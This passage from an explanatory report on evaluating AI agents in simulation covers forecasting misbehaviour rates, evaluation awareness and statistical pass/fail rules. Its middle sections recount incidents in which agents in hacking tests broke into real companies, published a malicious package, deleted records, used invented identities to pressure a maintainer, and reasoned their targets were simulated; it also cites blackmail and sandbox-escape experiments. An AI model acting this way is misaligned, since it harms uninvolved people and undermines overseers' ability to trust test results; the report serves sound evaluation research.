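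The advantage of replayed conversations may also be shrinking for agents. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mixture of models, so the gap could reflect the models as much as the simulator. When OpenAI left out every task where either model voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this can't remove awareness that stayed silent. (A later section covers agents that acted on the belief that nothing around them was real.)

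Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra in its own scenarios. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### What the forecasts can miss

Rare behaviours may never appear in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would be absent from 37% of samples of 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be absent from about 90% of simulations of a million conversations, yet happen about 100 times in a billion real ones. Testers could deliberately sample more of the risky conversations and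 then reweight the results, but this helps only if they know which conversations are risky.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar weakness. It found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and the team infers that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the search always finds a kind that appears ten or more times. The only evidence of its sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking, the most common misbehaviour in the study, in GPT-5.1 before release.

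The simulation also misses requests that depend on new abilities, because its conversation openings come from people who were using an older model. If a new model can run a business or control a phone, its users will ask for things that no earlier conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps in ability.

The same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate, so comparing the two doesn't test the graders. If a grader missed half of all lies both in simulation and in real use, the forecast could match the measured rate while the true rate was twice as high as either. Graders for deception also depend on the model's written reasoning, which future models may leave out or learn to disguise.

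Changes to the simulator can make a forecast impossible to check. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated before release that about 0.056% of replies would break the harassment policy, and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By the next release, OpenAI had changed its simulator so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old simulator until it has checked the forecast.

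Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI studying its own models with private data. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data, so it also tested WildChat, a public set of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT. Forecasts from simulations that started from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. This is accurate enough for an outsider to notice a large discrepancy in a developer's published figures, but not to decide whether a model passes when its result is close to the limit.

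### Forecasts by other developers

According to a summary in *Claude Code*, Anthropic also replayed internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cutting them off just before that point and having two models continue. In sessions that originally came from Claude Opus 4.6, that model did something destructive again about 40% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so about 15% of the time. These rates don't predict how often either model does damage in use, because Anthropic chose sessions that had already gone wrong. Chance also has a large effect on the results, since Opus 4.6 usually didn't repeat its own mistake in the same situation.

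The closest parallel to OpenAI's comparison comes from the digital bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four versions of a customer-service agent that had already been in use. This simulator did invent its customers. It ranked the best and worst versions correctly and swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The largest error was for the worst version, which had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in real conversations, so a limit of 0.5 would have produced a false alarm.

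The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. Seven of the bank's experts correctly identified 84% of real conversations and 70% of simulated ones from the text alone.

Nubank then used simulation to choose changes and tested two of them on real customers. A new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human support by 4.9 percentage points, and a later change of model raised it by another 8.8. The first test doesn't directly confirm the simulated result, because the chosen version beat an earlier draft of the new agent in simulation but was compared with the agent it was replacing in the live test. Both live tests included only candidates that had done well enough in simulation, so they can't show how many rejected candidates would have worked.

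## Incidents in which agents took the real world for a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. In several cases, the agent wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. These incidents are few, but they are valuable evidence because a sealed simulator can't show how an agent acts when it wrongly says its targets are simulated.

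### Four incidents at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three incidents. In September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis of them and added a fourth incident, from January. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a machine on an imitation network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The agents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits.

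| Model | What it did to real systems | How its reasoning described them | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on a public software registry, then entered a security company's database | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | A sealed replica of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
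| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and read personal information | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

Only the first two models in the table took the real world for a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it attacked was real but assumed it had permission. It attacked the same company in four separate runs, and the table describes the one Anthropic studied most closely. The Opus 4.6 version never called its surroundings simulated.

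Faults in the tests also gave two of the agents a reason to look beyond their targets. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally cut off its own target and then tried eight times to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration blocked the command. These faults left the agents with an impossible task and an open connection, whereas the faults in the international exercise described earlier made agents look less capable.

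### What the models believed

In its July account, Anthropic said that the models believed their targets were part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew the claim about belief as too strong, because the only evidence was the models' own statements. It now faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

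The bias is clearest in Mythos 5's run. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, and never seriously reconsidered. Anthropic later showed each tool response from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% of them as signs of a real system.

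This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not seen the prompt. An agent that has just read that it has no internet access has good reason to doubt that a realistic website is real. But enough evidence should overcome that doubt. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign of realism is four times as likely on the real internet as in an imitation. After four independent signs, it should be about 72% sure that it is on the real internet.

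The signs are not independent, though, because a single assumption, that someone has copied the whole internet, explains all of them. An agent that suspects this has to test it directly, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically. The research model ran tests but wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. When Anthropic re-ran that stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

Anthropic also paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later. Evidence that the environment was real grew over the same period, so the model's stated belief moved in the wrong direction.

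The answers also depended on who would see them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic presented the question as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic also found signs of doubts that the model hadn't voiced, using tools that interpret a model's internal activity, but considers those results inconclusive on their own.

### Re-runs with edited evidence

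Anthropic therefore tested whether the belief changed what the models did. It cut each transcript at a chosen point, changed the evidence that the model had just seen, and let the model continue many times. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, evidence that the target is real should stop it.

Such evidence changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. Adding signs of realism just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test's boundaries stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet had more effect. It stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, though the model still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of re-runs.

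Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real. Anthropic tried adding another sign that the target was real and, separately, two signs that the attack was unauthorised.

| Change to the transcript | Any action against the target | Scans, changes or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
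| Forceful message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages fit 48 re-runs of each version. If that is the number, 69% and 67% differ by one re-run, and realism could still raise or lower the rate by up to about 20 points. The fall to 23% is far too large to be chance. Information about its permission, which the original prompt had left unclear, therefore affected Opus 4.7's behavior much more than how real the target looked. The prompt's wording is a simulator setting, and a sensitivity analysis that varied only the target's realism would have missed its effect.

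The timing of an instruction can matter as much as its wording. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A short test that states the rules just before the agent has to apply them could therefore make the agent look much more obedient than it would be ten hours into a task.

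In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its most recent model, a research model, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. But when Anthropic re-ran the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

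Another change had a much larger effect. When the instructions let the research model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it ended it every time within four turns of learning that its target was down. A tester could also easily overlook whether an agent has a way to give up.

These re-runs have their own limits. Each one begins with a long record of what the model had already done, which may encourage it to continue. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model wrote the tool responses. The results are better evidence of what influences an agent already on a harmful course than of how often agents start on one.

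### The incidents rebuilt in simulation

To study whole runs and include newer models, Anthropic rebuilt the situation in a simulator. A language model acting as an automated auditor gave each model a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. This time the internet was simulated. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system.

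In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did severe harm 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, the two newest models. If each model had 150 runs, chance could shift these rates by about six to eight percentage points. Mythos 5's rate would still be clearly higher than the other two, but chance could explain the two-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The two newest models did better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had rates of 21% and 22%. With a limit of 25%, which is far too lenient for real use, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would have passed and the two newest models would have failed, even though Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 were among the models that had attacked real systems.

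Anthropic warns against drawing such fine distinctions between the models, because their order depends on details of how the auditor works. A second reconstruction, which tested whether agents would try to escape a simulated sandbox during ordinary programming work, supports that warning. In that test, Sonnet 4.6 tried most often, in 70% of runs, followed by Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

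Anthropic also thinks the absolute rates are probably too high, because the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour. It does not know how often real users give an agent an impossible task with unclear permission. The 82% therefore applies to situations designed to produce harm, like the 30% for the knife-carrying robot in the first section.

### When the model is right that the scene is fake

In every run with severe harm, the model said that something in the scene was fake. The newest models did severe harm only after saying that the environment was a simulation. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors.

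The difficulty is that they were correct. One explanation is that these models detect simulations well and would behave safely on the real internet. Another is that they call a scene fake when they want to carry on, and would do the same in reality. Both predict the same results in a simulator, because there the statement is always true. The rate of harm in any setting can be divided as follows:

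harm rate = P(says fake) × P(harm | says fake) + P(says real) × P(harm | says real)

In the reconstruction, the second product was zero. To predict what happens in use, a tester needs to know how often the model calls a real situation fake, and a simulator can't measure that. Suppose Mythos 5.1 called the scene fake in 55% of simulated runs and did severe harm in 60% of those, which would give its rate of 33%. If it otherwise behaved the same way in real use, its rate of severe harm there would be 33% if it also called 55% of real situations fake, but only 3% if it called 5% of them fake.

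In the real incident, Mythos 5 did mistake the real world for a simulation. No comparable incident is known for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, so their 31% and 33% could reflect skill at detecting simulations, a bad habit of assuming that situations are simulated, or some of each. Anthropic says that the auditor may have revealed the simulation, for example through messages from supposed people that read like a language model's writing. If so, the models had good reason to conclude that they were in a simulation, and their conclusion is less worrying.

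Training may encourage models to assume they are in a simulation, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and the assumption is usually right there. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were simulated in those episodes, but the same reasoning does damage when a model mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

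An older experiment found the opposite relation between belief and harm. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4, which newer models have surpassed, was handling email at a fictional company when it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers first asked the model to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

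Evaluation awareness may therefore make an agent look safer or less safe, depending on what the model thinks the test is for. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave well, but one that decides a hacking exercise is simulated loses a reason to hold back. Measured rates of awareness don't show which effect is occurring, so testers can't use them alone to correct the rate of unsafe behavior measured in a simulation.

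### AISI's incident

The incident at AISI also involved Mythos 5, but this time the internet access was deliberate. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its standard practice at the time was to give agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

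In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think the challenge had no solution within its scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI said in August that its evidence was mixed and that it could not be certain what the agent had believed.

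Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated copies of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

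The second finding matters most for the confound, because if a model attacks even where it says that real people would suffer, its claim that the scene is fake can't fully explain the attack. The evidence still comes from simulations, and asking the question may change what the model thinks about. But the finding agrees with Anthropic's edited re-runs, where signs of realism changed Mythos 5's statements but not its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour in a simulator as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Discarding such runs would have removed every severe harm from Anthropic's reconstruction.

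According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised that they were being tested. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported some evidence for training. A version of Mythos 5 trained more on tasks where the right response is to stop showed less biased reasoning, averaging about 2.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.1 for the released version. That comparison was also run in simulation, so it doesn't rule out that the models recognised the test.

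### From cases to rates

A single confirmed case proves that a failure can happen, and these cases also prove that earlier tests missed it. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe in Mythos 5, so those checks had in effect wrongly cleared the model. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of realism with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its scope.

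The cases can't show how often the failure occurs, because the answer depends on which runs we count.

| Runs counted | Harmful or unsanctioned runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search, several models | 6 | 0.004% |
| 35 AISI runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3% |
| 43 AISI runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 21% |
| 150 simulated runs of Mythos 5 | about 123 | 82% |

The count of nine comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). None of these rates describes ordinary use. The first covers many tasks that may have given the agent no reason to look beyond its target. The last comes from an auditor trying to provoke harm. AISI's runs all used the same challenge, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off.

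AISI's runs also influenced one another, because testers cannot reset the internet between runs as they can a sandbox. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. If the nine runs had been independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 10% to 36%. They were not, so the true uncertainty is larger.

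The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used a model to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases as serious. By the time Anthropic announced the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

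Most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from the company that trained the models. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of what happened.

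Anthropic has added the reconstructed scenarios to its pre-release tests, and is adapting those tests to include runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents. It still calls finding every failure before release an unsolved problem. There are too many possible situations to test them all, and models' actions may eventually become too sophisticated to simulate realistically. The new scenarios can catch a repeat of these incidents, but passing them is weaker evidence that a model will avoid failures nobody has seen.

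## How to report a verdict close to the limit

A tester who counts unsafe runs gets a rate with a margin of error, and sometimes the limit falls inside that margin. Laboratories that check grocery scales, police radars and water samples have the same problem and have agreed on rules for handling it. The standard text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to deciding whether an item meets a requirement when the measurement is uncertain. It comes from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, which covers the measurements that laws and trade depend on.

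### Simple acceptance and guard bands

The simplest rule compares the reading with the limit and ignores the margin of error. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the user agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. If a reading is exactly at the limit, the true value is about as likely to be above it as below, so either decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong. People who use this rule therefore usually cap the uncertainty. In one of OIML's examples, the uncertainty may be at most a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument.

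The alternative is a guard band, a gap between the limit and the highest reading that the tester will accept. If *u* is the standard uncertainty of the reading, a common rule is:

accept if reading ≤ limit − 2*u*

With normally distributed errors, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. A wider gap lowers that chance. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, puts it at under 5% for a gap of about 1.7*u* and under 0.16% for 3*u*. The gap puts the producer at a disadvantage, because the tester rejects more items that were actually fine.

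A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. OIML describes a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, officers need a reading of at least 107 km/h. That band protects the driver and leaves more of the risk with other road users.

With a band on each side of the limit, readings inside the bands support neither a pass nor a fail. ILAC lets laboratories report these as a "conditional pass" or a "conditional fail", depending on which side of the limit they fall, but says either label can have up to a 50% chance of being wrong. A reader could easily mistake a conditional pass for a pass, so "inconclusive" is the safer label for an agent's result.

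ILAC also distinguishes the risk for one item from the average risk over everything a laboratory accepts. The average can be 2% while one accepted item has a risk of nearly 50%. The average may be enough for someone who manages thousands of similar instruments. A developer tests only a few agents and may give each one to millions of people, so the risk for each agent matters more than the average.

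### A three-way rule for agents

For an agent with *k* unsafe runs out of *n* and a limit of *c*, the corresponding rule is:

- pass if an agent with a true rate of exactly *c* would have *k* or fewer unsafe runs at most 5% of the time
- fail if such an agent would have *k* or more unsafe runs at most 5% of the time
- inconclusive otherwise

This is the same as requiring the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound to be below the limit for a pass, and the lower bound to be above it for a fail. With 200 runs and a limit of 5%, an agent exactly at the limit has 4 or fewer unsafe runs in 2.6% of tests and 5 or fewer in 6.2%, so an agent can have at most 4 unsafe runs and pass. An agent at the limit has 16 or more in 4.4% of tests and 15 or more in 7.8%, so it takes at least 16 to fail. Anything from 5 to 15 is inconclusive.

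*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a similar rule based on a two-sided 95% interval. In one example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its runs. The result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

The next table shows how the rule treats agents with the four true rates from the eight-simulator example, with 200 runs each.

| True rate | Pass under simple acceptance | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
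|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 94.8% | 5.2% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 82.0% | 9.5% | 89.8% | 0.7% |
| 6% | 34.1% | 0.6% | 84.5% | 14.9% |
| 9% | 2.5% | under 0.1% | 27.5% | 72.5% |

Simple acceptance passes an agent with a true rate barely above 5% about 58% of the time, while the three-way rule passes it less than 3% of the time. The drawback of the three-way rule, shown in the second row, is that nine times out of ten the tester can't say that an agent with a true rate of 4% is acceptable, even though it is.

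The rule can require stronger evidence for a pass than for a fail. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of a model that picks among options, many of the tests pass only if the whole interval is on the safe side of the threshold, but fail as soon as the estimate is on the wrong side. In the example above, this would change the verdict for 11 to 15 unsafe runs to a fail. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable when the harm is irreversible.

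### Narrowing the inconclusive band

More runs make the band narrower. These are the counts for a 5% limit:

| Runs | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail | Inconclusive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0–1 | 2–9 | 10 or more | 2.0–9.0% |
| 200 | 0–4 | 5–15 | 16 or more | 2.5–7.5% |
| 500 | 0–16 | 17–33 | 34 or more | 3.4–6.6% |
| 1,000 | 0–38 | 39–62 | 63 or more | 3.9–6.2% |
| 2,000 | 0–83 | 84–116 | 117 or more | 4.2–5.8% |

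An agent can't pass with fewer than 59 runs, even if every run is safe. Halving the width of the band takes about four times as many runs. An agent with a true rate of 3% needs 800 to 900 runs for a 90% chance of passing, and one at 4% needs about 3,700.

If a tester adds runs after an inconclusive result and checks again, the chance of error increases. Suppose an agent's true rate is just above the limit. If the tester checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first pass, the chance of a wrong pass rises from 5% to about 17%.

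Bhardwaj recommends the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for checking results repeatedly. The tester picks one unsafe-run rate that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, such as 4% and 6%, and keeps a running score. An unsafe run adds ln(0.06/0.04), or 0.405, and a safe run subtracts 0.021. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.94 and fails if it rises to +2.94. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 5% for agents with rates at or below 4% or at or above 6%, and it is higher for agents between those rates.

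An agent with no unsafe runs passes after 140 runs. On average, the test takes about 175 runs for an agent with a true unsafe rate of 1%, 660 at 4%, 580 at 6% and 170 at 9%. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 1,270 runs whatever the agent's true rate.

None of this corrects for the discrepancy between the simulator and reality. OIML's rules assume that the tester has already corrected for every recognised significant systematic error. Few testers of agents can do that, but they can widen the guard band instead. Suppose earlier comparisons with real use show that a simulator understates the unsafe-action rate by up to two percentage points. To pass, an agent must then be shown to have a simulated rate below 3%, which with 200 runs means no more than one unsafe run. A fail still takes 16 unsafe runs, because in this example the simulator never overstates the rate.

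### What to do with an inconclusive result

A verdict of "inconclusive" leaves open what to do next. A developer in a hurry can treat it as "no evidence of harm" and release the agent, while someone who opposes the release can demand more tests indefinitely. The tester should therefore set a default action and a budget for further runs before the test starts. If the result is still inconclusive when the budget runs out, the default applies.

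The right default depends on the harm. For an agent that moves money or controls machinery, the default could be to hold the release. If mistakes are easy to reverse, a small supervised release may be better, since it also produces the real observations that the tester lacks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, takes the cautious approach. Developers who sign it proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. They must also include a safety margin, which works like a guard band and has to account for factors such as the accuracy of similar past assessments. Developers choose the size of the margin.

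Testers also have to report how many results were inconclusive, because leaving them out can make a score look better. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, show this with V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. The model had to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones in 506 tests, each run under four configurations. If it was right in two and wrong in two, the test counted as inconclusive. After a change to the testing software, accuracy on the decided tests rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226. This happened only because the number of inconclusive tests rose from 36 to 64, which left fewer decided tests to divide by.

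A report also needs a rule for missing results. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering agents, separates checks that don't apply to a task from checks whose evidence is missing, for example because a run crashed. If evidence for a required check is missing, the task counts as unsuccessful and stays in the total. With the same rule in a safety test, a developer can't lower the reported unsafe-action rate by losing the logs of the worst runs.

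A developer could also adjust the limit after seeing the results. Seven unsafe runs in 200 would pass under simple acceptance but be inconclusive under the three-way rule, and 12 would pass under either rule if the limit were 10%. ILAC therefore expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement. Zhan and colleagues, whose smart-home audit ends in "clear", "abstain" or "escalate", locked their thresholds with cryptographic hashes before opening the test data, so that any later change would show. For an agent, the locked plan should also include the number of runs, the simulators and the default action. If the tester later finds a real fault, such as a broken grader, they should publish the results both with and without the correction.

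### Four ways to summarise eight simulators

Suppose a tester runs the customer-service agent from the earlier example 200 times in each of the eight simulators and gets the counts below, which are made up for illustration. Each interval runs from the lower to the upper one-sided 95% bound.

| User | Tools | Tasks | Unsafe runs | Rate | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Working | Short | 2 | 1.0% | 0.2–3.1% | Pass |
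| Polite | Working | Long | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7–6.5% | Inconclusive |
| Polite | Faulty | Short | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–1.5% | Pass |
| Polite | Faulty | Long | 9 | 4.5% | 2.4–7.7% | Inconclusive |
| Pushy | Working | Short | 3 | 1.5% | 0.4–3.8% | Pass |
| Pushy | Working | Long | 8 | 4.0% | 2.0–7.1% | Inconclusive |
| Pushy | Faulty | Short | 13 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.1% | Inconclusive |
| Pushy | Faulty | Long | 21 | 10.5% | 7.1–14.8% | Fail |

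The tester could report only the result from the default simulator, in the top row, where the agent passes comfortably. This is defensible if service records show that nearly all real use looks like the default, or if the aim is to compare one version of the agent with the next. Otherwise it hides the failure in the bottom row.

A second option is to report the share of simulators that pass. Here, three of the eight pass, one fails and four are inconclusive. The share makes sense if the agent is going to many companies and the eight simulators represent them in the right proportions, because it then estimates what fraction of those companies would get an acceptable agent. If the agent will meet all eight conditions equally often, the average is better. The average here is a pass, at 3.9% with an upper bound of 4.8%, so a report has to state the assumed use.

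Reporting the result from the worst plausible simulator gives a fail. This suits irreversible harms, limits meant to protect every group of users, and situations where an attacker can choose the conditions. But a worst-case rule can fail every agent, and chance alone can make this happen. Under simple acceptance, an agent whose true rate of unsafe runs is 4% in all eight simulators would fail in at least one of them about 80% of the time. Requiring 16 unsafe runs for a fail reduces this to between 5% and 6%, but ten two-valued settings would give 1,024 simulators, and at least one wrong fail would then be almost certain.

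Bhardwaj handles this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With eight simulators, the correction raises the number of unsafe runs needed for a first fail from 16 to 19. A pass needs no correction if the agent has to pass in every simulator, because an agent that is over the limit in any one of them has less than a 5% chance of passing there. Rerunning the worst simulator with fresh runs also helps, since the highest of several measured rates tends to be too high. In this example, the highest measured rate is 10.5% and the true rate is 9%.

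A worst-case rule also fails every agent if the tester keeps imagining nastier customers. The tester can prevent this by including only values supported by something like service records, a past incident or an expert's stated range, and by fixing the list before the test.

Finally, the tester can name the pair of settings behind the failure. With both pushy users and faulty tools, the agent was unsafe in 34 of 400 runs (8.5%), compared with 29 of 1,200 (2.4%) in the other six simulators. This is the most useful fact for the developer, who could have the agent hand the conversation to a person whenever the refund tool breaks. The finding needs a check, because a tester who looks through all twelve pairs of settings will sometimes find a bad one by luck. An agent exactly at the limit would produce a pair this bad less than 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation here.

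For a safety decision, the report should usually base its verdict on the worst plausible simulator and list the pair of settings next to it. The report can also include the default result, labeled as the default.

### A specimen report

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | One version of a customer-service agent, handling refund requests in simulated conversations |
| Rule, set before testing | The limit is 5% unsafe runs. The agent passes if every simulator has 4 or fewer unsafe runs in 200 and fails if any has 19 or more. Anything else is inconclusive. |
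| Settings varied | Polite or pushy user, working or faulty tools, short or long tasks. All eight combinations, 200 runs each, none missing. |
| Rate with interval | Default simulator: 1.0% (0.2–3.1%). Worst simulator: 10.5% (7.1–14.8%). |
| Verdict | Fail. The agent fails in one simulator, passes in three and is inconclusive in four. |
| Action | No release. The developer may submit a version that hands over to a person when the refund tool fails. |
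| What would change the verdict | Evidence that pushy users and tool faults don't occur together in real use would change it to inconclusive. A pass would also need more runs with long tasks. |
| Not tested | Real customers, attempted fraud, languages other than English, and whether the agent recognised the test |

Without the entry on what would change the verdict, readers might assume that one repair would be enough. Even excluding the two simulators that combine pushy users with faulty tools, three of the remaining six are inconclusive. Their true rates are 4%, so each would need about 3,700 runs for a 90% chance of passing.

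A report can also give the range of limits over which its verdict holds, as *Rigel-Ladon* does for its own thresholds. Here, after the correction for eight simulators, the verdict would still be a fail at any limit up to about 5.8%. Readers who prefer a different limit can then see whether they would reach the same verdict, as they would at 5.5% but not at 8%.

The rule has little power with so few runs. At the true rates, it would return a fail about 46% of the time and would otherwise almost always be inconclusive. A tester who calculated this in advance might use fewer runs on the three simulators with a 1% rate and more on the others.

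### How developers word close results

Some of the threshold judgements in Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models were close. One threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, but held this view "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

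The wording for Claude Opus 5 is much firmer. Anthropic stated that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and is not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Readers can tell from the difference which judgement was close. Keeping the safeguards in place is also a sensible default, because it limits the damage if the judgement about CB-2 is wrong.

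"Some uncertainty" is too vague, because it could mean a 5% chance of being over the threshold or a 40% chance. CB-2 is a judgement about ability based on many kinds of evidence, so no one can calculate a binomial bound for it. A developer could still give a rough probability, or name the test result that would have changed its mind.

Apollo Research was more explicit when it said that its results for GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, which amounts to an inconclusive verdict. Developers who sign the European Commission's code have to tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. Stating those conditions would help with close results of every kind.

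## What counts as adequate validation

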